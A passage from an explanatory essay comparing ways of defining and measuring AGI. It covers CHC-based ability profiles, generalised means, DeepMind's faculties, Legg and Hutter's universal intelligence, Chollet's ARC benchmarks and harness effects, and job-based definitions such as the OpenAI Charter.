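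The most serious gap was in storing new long-term memories, where both models scored zero. Testers ask the model for things like the ending of a novel draft it was shown the day before, or a balance sheet in a format agreed earlier in the week. A model's adjustable numbers normally stay fixed after training, so a conversation doesn't change them. Developers get around this by giving the model a very long text to read each time, which includes the earlier conversations. Similarly, they reduce invented facts by letting the model search for documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and say they create a brittle illusion of generality. In their view, using long texts as a substitute for memory takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience.

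These scores are now more than a year old. Hendrycks and colleagues give results only for GPT-4 and GPT-5 on their project website, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still relies on the same table. The original paper called a score of 100 within a year unlikely. The table still illustrates the method well, but it is poor evidence about the models of late 2026.

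### How to combine the scores

Adding up ten scores, each out of ten, gives their average (the arithmetic mean) as a percentage. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that this total can mislead. A system could score 90 with a zero for storing memories, which they say would leave it with a form of "amnesia". They recommend publishing a system's ability profile (its ten separate scores) along with the total.

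No such problem arises at 100, because a system can reach 100 only with full marks in every domain. The method of combining scores starts to matter when someone sets a lower pass mark, or asks how close a model has come. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that the arithmetic mean lets strength in one domain compensate for failure in another. He replaces it with the generalised mean, a family of averages with an adjustable exponent p. For n scores s₁ to sₙ:

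M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more. The formula is undefined at p = 0, but as p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of all n scores. At p = −1, the result is the harmonic mean, and as p approaches minus infinity, it approaches the lowest score.

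Take a system with 100 in nine domains and 0 in the tenth.

- The arithmetic mean is 900 divided by 10, or 90.
- With p = 0.5, the square roots of the scores are nine tens and a zero. Their average is 9, and squaring it gives 81.
- For the geometric mean, the product includes a zero, so the result is 0.

With the same profile and a pass mark of 80, the system would count as an AGI under the first two averages but not under the third.

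Fourati averages M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1, and calls a system coherent if its score does not fall much as the rule becomes stricter. GPT-4 gets 7 per cent on this measure and GPT-5 gets 24. (He gives GPT-5's arithmetic mean as 58, one point more than the total in the table above.) In support of the measure, he points out that 24 is much closer than 58 to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of visual puzzles, where two versions of the model scored about 10 and 18 per cent. This is weak support, because a percentage of puzzles solved and an average over ten abilities are different quantities and can be close by accident.

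The measure also depends heavily on how one treats a score of zero. Fourati replaces each zero with one millionth of the full score, so that a single zero does not make the whole mean zero. With that floor, the geometric mean in the example above is about 25. With a floor of 1 per cent, it would be 63. His table gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16, which would be 0 without the floor because GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories. A measure this sensitive to the difference between zero and a tiny score needs very precise tests at the bottom of the scale, and the tests that Hendrycks and colleagues describe are rough there.

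How the list divides abilities matters at least as much. Carroll treated learning and retrieval as separate broad abilities, but McGrew's later list of sixteen, which *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* reproduces, combines long-term storage and retrieval into one. If Hendrycks and colleagues had followed McGrew's list and averaged GPT-5's two memory scores, 0 and 4, into one score of 2, the arithmetic mean, now over nine domains, would have risen only from 57 to 61. The geometric mean would have risen from 0 to about 54, with no change in GPT-5's performance.

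Fourati also applies the geometric mean inside the domains, with the opposite effect. GPT-5's score for on-the-spot reasoning falls from 70 per cent to 19 per cent, mainly because of the one-point card-sorting test. Its score for hearing falls from 60 per cent to almost zero. Without the floor, a person who could not keep a beat would score zero for hearing as a whole.

The general idea behind the stricter measure is more convincing than any number it produces. Fourati argues that abilities depend on one another. People reason with the help of working memory and learn with the help of long-term memory, so a severe weakness in one ability should hold back the others. Hendrycks and colleagues make the same point by comparing a mind to an engine, whose power is limited by its weakest part. But their own results suggest that the parts are less closely connected in language models. GPT-5 got full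 marks for mathematics despite scoring four points for working memory and none for storing new memories. Its lack of memory must limit it on some tasks, such as a job that lasts for months, but evidently not on all.

### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

Google DeepMind proposed a different list in March 2026. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, draw on neuroscience and cognitive science as well as on mental tests. Shane Legg, who suggested the name "artificial general intelligence" to Goertzel, is one of the authors, and the proposal builds on the company's earlier Levels of AGI. Their ten faculties begin with eight basic ones:

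- perception
- generation, which means producing text, speech or actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, which is knowledge and control of one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting an impulse.

The other two faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the first eight. Mathematics and reading make up a fifth of the marks in the earlier test but are not separate faculties in this list. Burnell and colleagues also leave speed out of the ten and want to measure it separately.

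They propose testing a system on private tasks, giving the same tasks to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, and reporting what percentage of those adults the system beats on each faculty. They do not add up the results. They say a system below the human median on even one faculty "shows significant cognitive weaknesses", and they think that lagging behind people in any faculty shows that a system cannot match the generality of human intelligence.

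Few people would meet that standard. By definition, only half of people beat the median on any one faculty. If the ten faculties were unrelated, one person in 1,024 would beat it on all ten. Human abilities tend to go together, but even if every pair of faculties correlated at 0.5 and scores followed the usual bell curve, only about one person in eleven would do so. Most people therefore have what Burnell and colleagues would call a significant weakness in a machine. They do not say that a system must beat the median on every faculty to be an AGI, and a lower threshold, such as the tenth percentile, would better fit the idea of a full profile. It would exclude a machine that lacks an ability nearly everyone has, without requiring it to be better than average at everything.

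Burnell and colleagues profile only hypothetical systems, because good tests for several faculties do not exist yet. When the framework came out, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a contest in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, with $200,000 in prizes for tests of the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Hendrycks and colleagues have no separate domain for most of these, so a model could in principle score 100 on their test and still fail DeepMind's.

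### Do human tests work on machines?

Kaj Sotala, who searched the early literature for definitions of AGI, thinks that machines' scores on human IQ tests are meaningless. The tests work because certain abilities happen to correlate in people, so measuring one gives information about the rest. For example, people who reason well can work out more new words from context, so among people who grew up with the same language, a large vocabulary suggests good reasoning. It suggests much less about someone from another country, who encountered different words, and almost nothing about a system that has read most of the internet.

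Sanghi and Dowe's IQ-test program of 2003 shows how poorly a test score can reflect the ability it is meant to measure. The program needed little more than a list of 25,143 words for questions about prefixes and suffixes, and routines that looked for patterns such as equal steps or Fibonacci numbers. Sanghi and Dowe wanted to show that conventional IQ tests are unsuitable for machines, and did not think the program was intelligent.

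Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make the objection more precise. They compare giving a language model a human test to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but a zero would not mean the robot had died. A test means the same thing in two groups only if members with the same amount of the hidden ability have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to. Statisticians call this measurement invariance. In the factor analysis equation, it requires the constant, the loading and the noise to be the same for both groups. If a vocabulary test has a loading of 0.7 on reasoning in people and close to zero in models, a model's vocabulary score is no guide to how well it reasons.

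The paper's example comes from personality tests. These often contain pairs of opposite statements, where agreeing with one raises the score for a trait and agreeing with the other lowers it. A model that picks the same answer every time therefore gets a middling score, and it looks human because most people also score near the middle. Olawale Salaudeen co-wrote both this paper and *A Definition of AGI*.

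One could answer that models' scores do correlate across tests, much as people's do. Krakauer collected the results of 39 models on 14 benchmarks. Among the eight benchmarks with enough data, all 28 pairs correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.82, and a single factor accounted for more of the variation than it does in people. But Krakauer cautions that early models were bad at everything and later ones were good at everything, which produces correlations by itself, and that all the models learned from similar text. The pattern was also weaker among newer models. One factor explained 92 per cent of the variation on four benchmarks for models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64 per cent for those released from September 2024 onwards, when developers had begun to train models to reason at length, though this later group contained only four models. Sühr and colleagues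 add that correlations between benchmarks may simply reflect how much computation went into training.

A better answer for Hendrycks and colleagues is that much of their test does not depend on such correlations. Asking a model what the user said yesterday, for example, tests memory directly rather than using the reply to estimate some other ability. The 2003 program does not undermine a test like this, because it would score zero on almost everything in the table. The objection is strongest for items like the knowledge questions, if someone takes a high score on them as a sign of good reasoning.

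But if the items do not stand for anything beyond themselves, the century of research behind CHC no longer explains why these ten domains are the right ones for a machine. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes the related point that psychologists developed the theory independently of AI, but people working on AI chose how to adapt the tests and weight the results, and they need to defend those choices separately.

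Factor analysis can also miss important abilities because it relies on differences between people. If every adult had some ability to exactly the same degree, it would not correlate with anything, and the method would not detect it. CHC therefore describes well how people differ in intelligence, but it may leave out abilities that intelligence requires. The abilities that nearly everyone shares are the ones most worth checking in a machine that already outperforms most people at university subjects.

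### The person with amnesia

Suppose an educated woman suffers brain damage and can no longer form lasting memories. She still talks well, solves new problems and knows everything she learned before the injury. With full marks in the other nine domains, she would score 90, but the geometric mean would give her 0. Judged by her lowest score, she would rank no higher than GPT-4, or than something with no abilities at all. But she is plainly intelligent, and most people would call her generally intelligent.

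Other domains besides memory have this problem. Someone who is deaf and blind would lose the 20 points for vision and hearing and 6 more for working memory with sounds and images, so they could score at most 74, however intelligent they are.

Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that they are defining a level of machine ability, not deciding which people are intelligent. A machine that matches a healthy, educated adult needs a working memory store because healthy, educated adults have one. That reply is consistent, but it means a system might be generally intelligent, as the injured woman is, without being an AGI in their sense. Having every core ability is then a reasonable standard for matching people, but general intelligence does not require it.

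The woman's case gives weaker support for calling GPT-5 generally intelligent than it may seem, because it covers one deficit and GPT-5 had several. Even if we leave out memory storage, GPT-5 has only 57 points out of 90, or 63 per cent. It was also weak in working memory, retrieval, vision and speed, and the woman was not. Duffy's example of Korsakoff's syndrome has the same limit.

She might also keep a notebook, which raises the question of what a tester should test. A language model can use notes too if its harness, the software that feeds it inputs and gives it tools, saves them and shows them to the model later. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably see this as another contortion that hides a missing ability. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system with its built-in tools, since that is what people use, and they want human participants to have the same tools. They admit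 that the intelligence we attribute to a model then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. A 2026 model with a good set of notes could remember yesterday's conversation under DeepMind's rules and still score zero for memory under a strict reading of Hendrycks and colleagues' test.

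## The case for measuring how well a system learns new things

Someone who has played chess for twenty years will usually beat a beginner, but that doesn't prove they are more intelligent. Giving both players a game that neither has seen would be a better test. Some researchers apply the same reasoning to machines and define intelligence as the ability to handle tasks one was not prepared for. A machine's knowledge and skills may come from intelligence or from an enormous amount of practice.

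Some psychologists thought this way about people long before. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) quote one who called intelligence "the capacity to acquire capacity", and ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child learns fast but makes mistakes that an adult would know to avoid. Legg and Hutter think that solving a hard problem at once shows experience, while solving it after a very long time may show only patience, since enough blind guessing can solve many problems. They want to measure how quickly someone adapts, given the difficulty of the problem.

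### Legg and Hutter's formula

They define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that acts, and an environment is whatever it acts on, such as a game or a job. In each round the agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number. Nobody explains the rules, so the agent has to learn from experience which actions pay. Its intelligence is

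Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), added up over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its intelligence.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(μ, π) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference computer.
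- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit.

The weights favour simple environments because Legg and Hutter think an intelligent agent should prefer the simplest explanation that fits what it has seen. On an IQ test, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, and its next value is 58.

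Three small games show how the sum works. The second and third are adapted from Legg and Hutter's examples. In every round, the agent presses left or right. The full reward is 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third, and so on.

- Right pays: pressing right earns the full reward.
- Alternation: pressing a different button from the round before earns the full reward, so the first round pays nothing.
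- Slide: at the bottom of a playground slide, left means rest, which earns a sixteenth of the full reward. Right means climb, which earns nothing, but in the next round the agent slides down whatever it presses and earns the full reward.

Suppose the shortest programs for these games are 2, 3 and 4 bits long (real ones would be much longer). One agent always presses right. A second alternates, starting with right. The third starts with right, repeats any press that earns a reward and switches after any press that doesn't.

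| Game | Weight | Always right | Alternates | Repeats what paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right pays | 1/4 | 1 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Alternation | 1/8 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Slide | 1/16 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 17/64 |
| **Weighted sum** | | **0.27** | **0.25** | **0.31** |

The third agent does worse than another agent in two of the three games but has the highest total, because it adjusts to the game it is in. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter rank the chess computer Deep Blue below a very simple program that records which responses have led to reward. Deep Blue gets a lot of reward in one complicated environment and almost none in the rest.

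The real sum has infinitely many terms, and no program can compute the weights exactly. Confirming an environment's complexity requires knowing that no shorter program describes it, but some shorter programs run forever without giving an answer, and no general method can identify all of them. Legg and Hutter accept this limit and compare their formula with the mathematical definition of a random sequence, which is also impossible to check completely but still specifies what practical tests are meant to detect. A tester could estimate the sum from a sample of environments, and Legg and Veness (2011) tried to build a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. The AGI Society lists another related test, by Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, which uses automatically generated interactive environments.

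The choice of reference computer is a more serious difficulty. On a different computer, the alternation game might take 2 bits and the first game 3. The agent that alternates would then narrowly win, by 0.229 to 0.225, although no agent had changed. Legg and Hutter expect such effects to be small for very capable agents, but they admit they have no elegant solution. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their focus on decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to simplicity. That appeal matters a great deal because the weights determine which environments count. Legg and Hutter are unsure how well a person would score, since much of the human brain is specialised for information from the human senses.

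### Skill that data can buy

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, an AI researcher who later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, proposed a different measure, based on how well a system learns new things. He began with machines that had beaten human champions, including OpenAI Five, which trained on 45,000 years of play in the video game Dota 2. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably within days. It could also play only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

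Chollet argues that a machine can gain skill without intelligence in two ways. Engineers can build the solution into it, as they did with Deep Blue, or they can give it enough practice. He imagines a program that stores every situation it has met along with a good response, and handles a new situation by finding the most similar one it has stored. With unlimited practice data, this program could master any video game, yet it would be no better at handling anything unlike its data. We therefore cannot judge how intelligent a machine is from its skill unless we also know what was built into it and how much practice it had.

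His full formula uses the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate it exactly either. In simplified form, a system's intelligence on one task is the expected value of

(skill × generalisation difficulty) / (priors + experience)

Priors are what the system knew about the task at the start, and experience is the useful new information it received while learning. Generalisation difficulty, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how far a good solution goes beyond what the system began with and what was enough to solve the practice examples. Chollet averages the result over a range of tasks, giving more weight to the tasks we value more.

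Suppose two systems start with priors of 0.1 and reach a skill of 0.8 on a task with a difficulty of 0.5. The first needed 0.3 units of experience, so it scores (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.1 + 0.3), or 1. The second needed 0.7, so it scores (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.1 + 0.7), or 0.5. They perform equally well, but on this definition the first is twice as intelligent. A program that started with the complete solution would score zero, because it would not have to generalise.

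Unlike Legg and Hutter, Chollet does not think there is a universal scale of intelligence. He says human intelligence looks general to us until we consider tasks it handles badly, just as an athlete's body looks fit for anything until we consider the surface of Venus. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a set of points but bad at finding the longest one. He therefore bases his measure on tasks that matter to people and on knowledge that infants seem to be born with, such as that objects persist when out of sight.

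He presents the definition as useful, not as the only correct one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, doubts that efficient learning is all we ordinarily mean by intelligence, but accepts it as one sign of intelligence. That seems reasonable. It would be odd to call a retired judge simply unintelligent if she now learns slowly but still reasons brilliantly about law.

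The definition is also hard to apply to a language model because it is unclear what counts as the learner. In Chollet's terms, the training procedure for a game-playing network is the intelligent system, and the finished network is only its product. But a finished language model can learn new tasks from a prompt, so it can be a learner too. Internet text counts as experience if the learner is the training procedure, while what the model retained from that text counts as priors if the learner is the finished model. Both lower the score, but only to the extent that they help with the task, so training on a million legal opinions would barely lower a model's score on a puzzle about coloured squares.

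### Puzzles and games without instructions

Chollet's paper introduced a set of puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The rule might be to complete a symmetrical pattern, or to move the red shape until it touches the blue one. The test-taker then gets a new first grid and has to draw the second, cell by cell, with no mistakes. Every puzzle has its own rule, and none requires language or schooling.

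*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes how scores on the first version of the test stayed low and then rose sharply. Developers scaled up basic language models more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024, yet the best score was still only about 34 per cent. At the end of 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3, which reasoned at length before answering, scored 76 per cent at about $200 a puzzle and 88 per cent at about $20,000 a puzzle.

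ARC-AGI-2 keeps the format but combines several rules in one puzzle. In one example, the test-taker must crop the grid to a frame, resize the coloured shapes and fit them into matching holes. At least two members of the public solved each puzzle in the final test sets. But people got only 66 per cent of the grids they tried right, so this does not mean that a typical person would score 100 per cent.

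ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation describes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), replaces the puzzles with small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells, has up to five keys and an undo button, and can click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do, which object the player controls or what counts as winning. The first level is easy enough to work as a tutorial, and in later levels the player has to combine what it has learned. To do well, a system has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan.

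The score depends on how many actions a system needs, compared with people who were also playing for the first time:

level score = (human actions / system's actions)²

If the human figure is 10 and a system takes 100 actions, it gets 1 per cent for that level. If it takes 20, it gets 25 per cent. Later levels count for more, and beating the human figure earns a small bonus, although a game's total cannot exceed 100 per cent. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that squaring heavily penalises aimless exploration. Thinking does not lower the score, because only moves in the game count. The human figure is roughly the median among people who completed the level, which leaves out everyone who gave up. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48 per cent on the public games.

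### From 3 per cent to 99.9

These are the main scores from May 2025 to September 2026. The ARC-AGI-3 scores are for games that the foundation keeps private.

- May 2025: o3 scored 3.0 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. Chollet and colleagues regarded anything under 5 per cent as noise.
- November 2025: a contest for purpose-built systems ended with a best score of 24 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, at 20 cents a puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).
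- March 2026: ARC-AGI-3 came out. The best score was 0.50 per cent, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got 0.20.
- Spring 2026: GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18, as reported in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.
- July 2026: GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent.
- September 2026: GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

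Developers may have made some of this progress by training models on large numbers of similar puzzles, which Chollet had tried to prevent. The foundation believes this happened with the first two versions of ARC, whether or not anyone intended it. A developer can have a model invent and solve puzzles in the same style, check the answers with a program, and then train on the reasoning that succeeded. After millions of rounds, a new puzzle is seldom very different from one in the training data. As evidence, the foundation cites Gemini 3's reasoning on a puzzle that used numbers for colours. The prompt didn't explain the numbers, but Google's model correctly took 3 to mean green and 6 to mean magenta. It had clearly seen many ARC puzzles, although this doesn't show how much they helped.

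For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation released only 25 games as demonstrations and kept 110 private, deliberately making the private games different from the public ones. This makes it harder to prepare for the test, but outsiders still cannot calculate the denominator of Chollet's formula, because they do not know how many similar games a company used in training.

### What the harness changes

Astra's two scores in September came from the same model playing the same private games. The runs differed in how much of its own thinking the model could use from one move to the next.

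OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete a Pokémon game but scored only 7.8 per cent on the simple-looking games in ARC-AGI-3. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), by OpenAI's Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders, explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its earlier moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work the game out again each time. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. Bigio and Sanders kept the reasoning and had the model summarise long records instead of losing them. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

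ARC Prize then tested Astra both ways. The standard harness passes on only the notes that the model chooses to write. The "provider adapter" also preserves its hidden reasoning and condenses long records. The two headline scores came from different settings for how much the model reasons, but the gap is large at every setting:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
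| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

When its reasoning was preserved, Astra did almost equally well however much it reasoned, and the test cost less at every setting. When its reasoning wasn't preserved, its performance depended very heavily on how much it reasoned, presumably because it had to reconstruct so much before each move.

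The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats 62.7 per cent as the result on the benchmark's own terms. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 99.9 per cent. The gap between 99.9 and Sol's 7.8 reflects different harnesses as well as different models. Comparing 7.8 with 62.7 is fairer and still shows a very large improvement in two months.

Whether the higher score reflects the model's own ability depends on what the harness adds. Some harnesses contain a person's ideas about how to play. The foundation reports that one such harness raised Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a version of one game and left it at 0 on another. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened and plan with it. This worked extremely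 well on the public games, but the researchers supplied part of the method, so in Chollet's terms the harness added priors.

The provider adapter adds no information about the games. It only lets the model keep what it has worked out, as the human players could. For a comparison with people, 99.9 therefore seems the better measure of how well Astra learns a game. The lower score also measures how well the model can write notes for a successor that remembers nothing. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to do that too, and now publishes both scores. But users normally get the model and its memory system together, so for many purposes it is right to judge the whole system.

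### Why ARC Prize does not call this AGI

With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected machines to need much more exploration than people even when they eventually won. The result also meets the target set in *ARC-AGI-3* of matching human efficiency on unfamiliar games.

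ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It does not call Astra AGI because the games cover only a small part of that range. Their rules are fixed, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and each level has a definite goal. Outside the games, people deal with changing circumstances and problems that nobody has defined. ARC Prize had said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove that AGI had arrived, so it did not change its standard after seeing the result.

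Its position is consistent, because a test can be good evidence of efficient learning without covering every skill. But the position leaves open what would be enough. ARC Prize is now considering tests of open-ended innovation and of systems that improve themselves, and few individuals would do well on either. If the next test requires abilities that most people lack, it will no longer measure the gap between machines and ordinary human learning.

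### The slow learner

Joscha Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet and would not use vast computing power for even the simplest query. The first objection is about training, which these games don't measure.

The two formal definitions give him little support on computing. Legg and Hutter deliberately leave it out, arguing that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call the rat more intelligent for having a smaller brain. Chollet mentions computing and energy as optional additions. But the difference in cost on the ARC games is large. Astra's best run cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 a game if there were 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

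The complaint about data is stronger, because under both definitions a system is more intelligent if it learns from less experience. Chen and colleagues reply, in a passage that Daily Nous readers discussed, that someone who took ten years to become a chess master is just as good a player as someone who took one, so less efficient learning need not mean less intelligence. Elisa Freschi objected that the gap between a child and a language model is much larger than the gap between those two players. She thinks the simplest explanation is that a baby recognises a pattern, whereas a model relies on the sheer amount of data.

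The chess example shows that slow learners can become as skilled as fast ones, but the dispute is about whether they are equally intelligent. Chollet would agree that the two masters play equally well but would say that, other things being equal, the faster learner is more intelligent. Chen and colleagues define intelligence by breadth and depth of ability, so for them it doesn't matter how each master learned the game. Neither side can refute the other with this example, because each interprets it using its own definition.

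A defender of the models could say that their training resembles human evolution more than a human childhood, since people also start life with the results of a long process they did not go through themselves. Chollet partly answers this by arguing that evolution can pass on only a little information through genes, and only about features of the world that stay the same for a very long time, so a newborn's knowledge is small and basic. A trained model, by contrast, starts with what it learned from a large share of everything people have written.

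Astra's results require a distinction between learning during training and learning afterward. Training a language model still takes far more text than any child hears, but the trained model can learn an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than most people need. Bach's objection still applies to training but no longer to what the model learns afterward, at least in small games with fixed rules. Unlike a person, a model without saved notes that has played ten of these games is no better prepared for the eleventh.

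## The case for measuring work done

A firm that hires a bookkeeper wants the books to balance. It cares much less about how fast she learned bookkeeping or what goes on in her head. Some definitions of AGI are likewise based only on the work a system can do.

The main argument for measuring work done is that if machines can do most paid work, wages, tax revenue and military power will change whether or not the machines understand anything. The blogger amistrongeryet argues in *Beyond the Turing Test* that the key question about AI is now whether it can hold down a job, partly because some doubters will never accept that a machine can "truly think". Work is also easier to check than thought, because a client either accepts a report or sends it back. And a job is harder to cram for than an exam, because it keeps producing problems that nobody listed in advance. So even people who define intelligence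 differently can treat success at a job as good evidence of it.

### Jobs, money and a bet

The simplest version is Nilsson's 2005 "employment test", which measures progress by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that AI programs can do acceptably. *What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, ranks it as harder than two other practical tests. One requires a robot to make coffee in an unfamiliar house, and the other, which Goertzel suggested, requires a robot to enrol at a university and earn a degree.

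The sample jobs in Nilsson's lecture slides include receptionist, financial examiner, computer programmer, housekeeping cleaner and roofer's helper. A language model without a body cannot do the last two, however good it is at the others. Nilsson also wanted one system that could learn any of these jobs, not a separate machine for each.

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now runs Microsoft's AI division, proposed a single large task instead. He would give an AI $100,000 and see whether it could turn the money into $1 million (Fortune, 2023). The AI would have to find a product to sell online, design it, get it manufactured and market it, with very little human help. In a column quoted by the Australian magazine Information Age, Suleyman wrote that he wanted to know whether the machine could have a meaningful impact, not whether it was "intelligent as such". *Can AI take $100,000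 & legally turn it into $1 million* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that when he repeated the idea in January 2026, he added that the AI must make the money legally. He described passing the test as a milestone on the way to AGI.

The technology site Hackaday objected that most people would fail this test too. A program could also pass by luck. If it staked $100,000 on one fair bet at nine to one, it would have a 10 per cent chance of ending up with $1 million, so if a hundred programs tried this, about ten would succeed. Running an online shop takes more skill than placing a bet, but one successful shop could still be a fluke, so a fair test would need many attempts.

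Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, turned the question into a bet. Gary Marcus is a prominent sceptic, and Miles Brundage is a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI. They chose ten tasks:

1. Follow a new film without help from reviews, including its plot twists and jokes.
2. Do the same for a new novel.
3. Write engaging short biographies without inventing anything.
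4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs that cite only real cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description.
7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human involvement.
8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar, on the same terms.
9. Make Nobel-level scientific discoveries, on the same terms.
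10. Turn any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

If AI systems can do eight of these by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. If not, Brundage will give $20,000. The AGI Society notes that the two men regard eight successes as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI.

One reader of Marcus and Brundage's post complained that tasks seven to nine demand more than AGI, since very few people can do any of them. Letting a system skip two of the ten tasks only partly fixes this, because it must still do at least one of those three. Two of the three are also hard to check. A panel of judges will decide the bet, and its members may disagree about what deserves an Oscar.

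### Four phrases in the OpenAI Charter

The best-known definition based on work is in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a looser description, "generally smarter than humans". Each of the four parts of the Charter's definition can be read leniently or strictly, so it is less exact than it looks.

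"Highly autonomous" excludes a system that does excellent work only while a person checks every step. An agent that works alone for a day and produces a finished program may well qualify, unless autonomy also requires the independent goals that Conner asked for.

The Charter's "outperform" is a stricter standard than Nilsson's "acceptably". A model that does accounts exactly as well as an average accountant would pass Nilsson's test but not the Charter's. The Charter leaves open whether a system must outperform the average worker or the best one, and whether speed and price count. For example, a system that makes slightly more mistakes than a human translator but costs a hundredth as much outperforms the translator only on price.

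Whether a system passes a test that requires it to do "most" work can depend on whether we count jobs or pay. Imagine a country with 40 office workers who each earn $100,000 and 60 manual workers who each earn $40,000. A system that can do all the office work and nothing else can do only 40 per cent of the jobs, but those jobs account for $4 million of the $6.4 million in wages, or 62.5 per cent.

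"Economically valuable" work includes cleaning and roofing, which counts against any system without a body, and excludes unpaid work such as raising one's own children. What counts as economically valuable also changes over time. Once a machine does a task cheaply, the task usually earns less and people move to other work. In 1800 most people worked on the land, and machines now do most of what they did. Progress is easy to measure if the Charter means the work of a fixed year, but if it means whatever people do for pay at the time, the set of tasks changes as machines take them over.

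### When the word was in a contract

These ambiguities once had legal consequences. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, had a licence to OpenAI's technology that covered only systems short of AGI, and OpenAI's board had the right to decide when AGI had arrived. By declaring AGI, the board could have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's most valuable model. The Information reported in December 2024 that the companies had also privately agreed on a financial test, which defined AGI as systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits for early investors. Under that test, a highly capable model that couldn't generate those profits would not be AGI, and critics like Marcus could fairly say that commercial interests had shaped the definition.

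In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that the board could no longer decide alone whether AGI had arrived, and that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration. If the panel agreed, OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft would end, but Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032. An amendment in April 2026 made the payments run until 2030 regardless of technical progress. In the same month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published new principles for the company. *OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise online, 2026) describes them as less concerned with a future AGI than the Charter was.

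### How long a task can a model finish?

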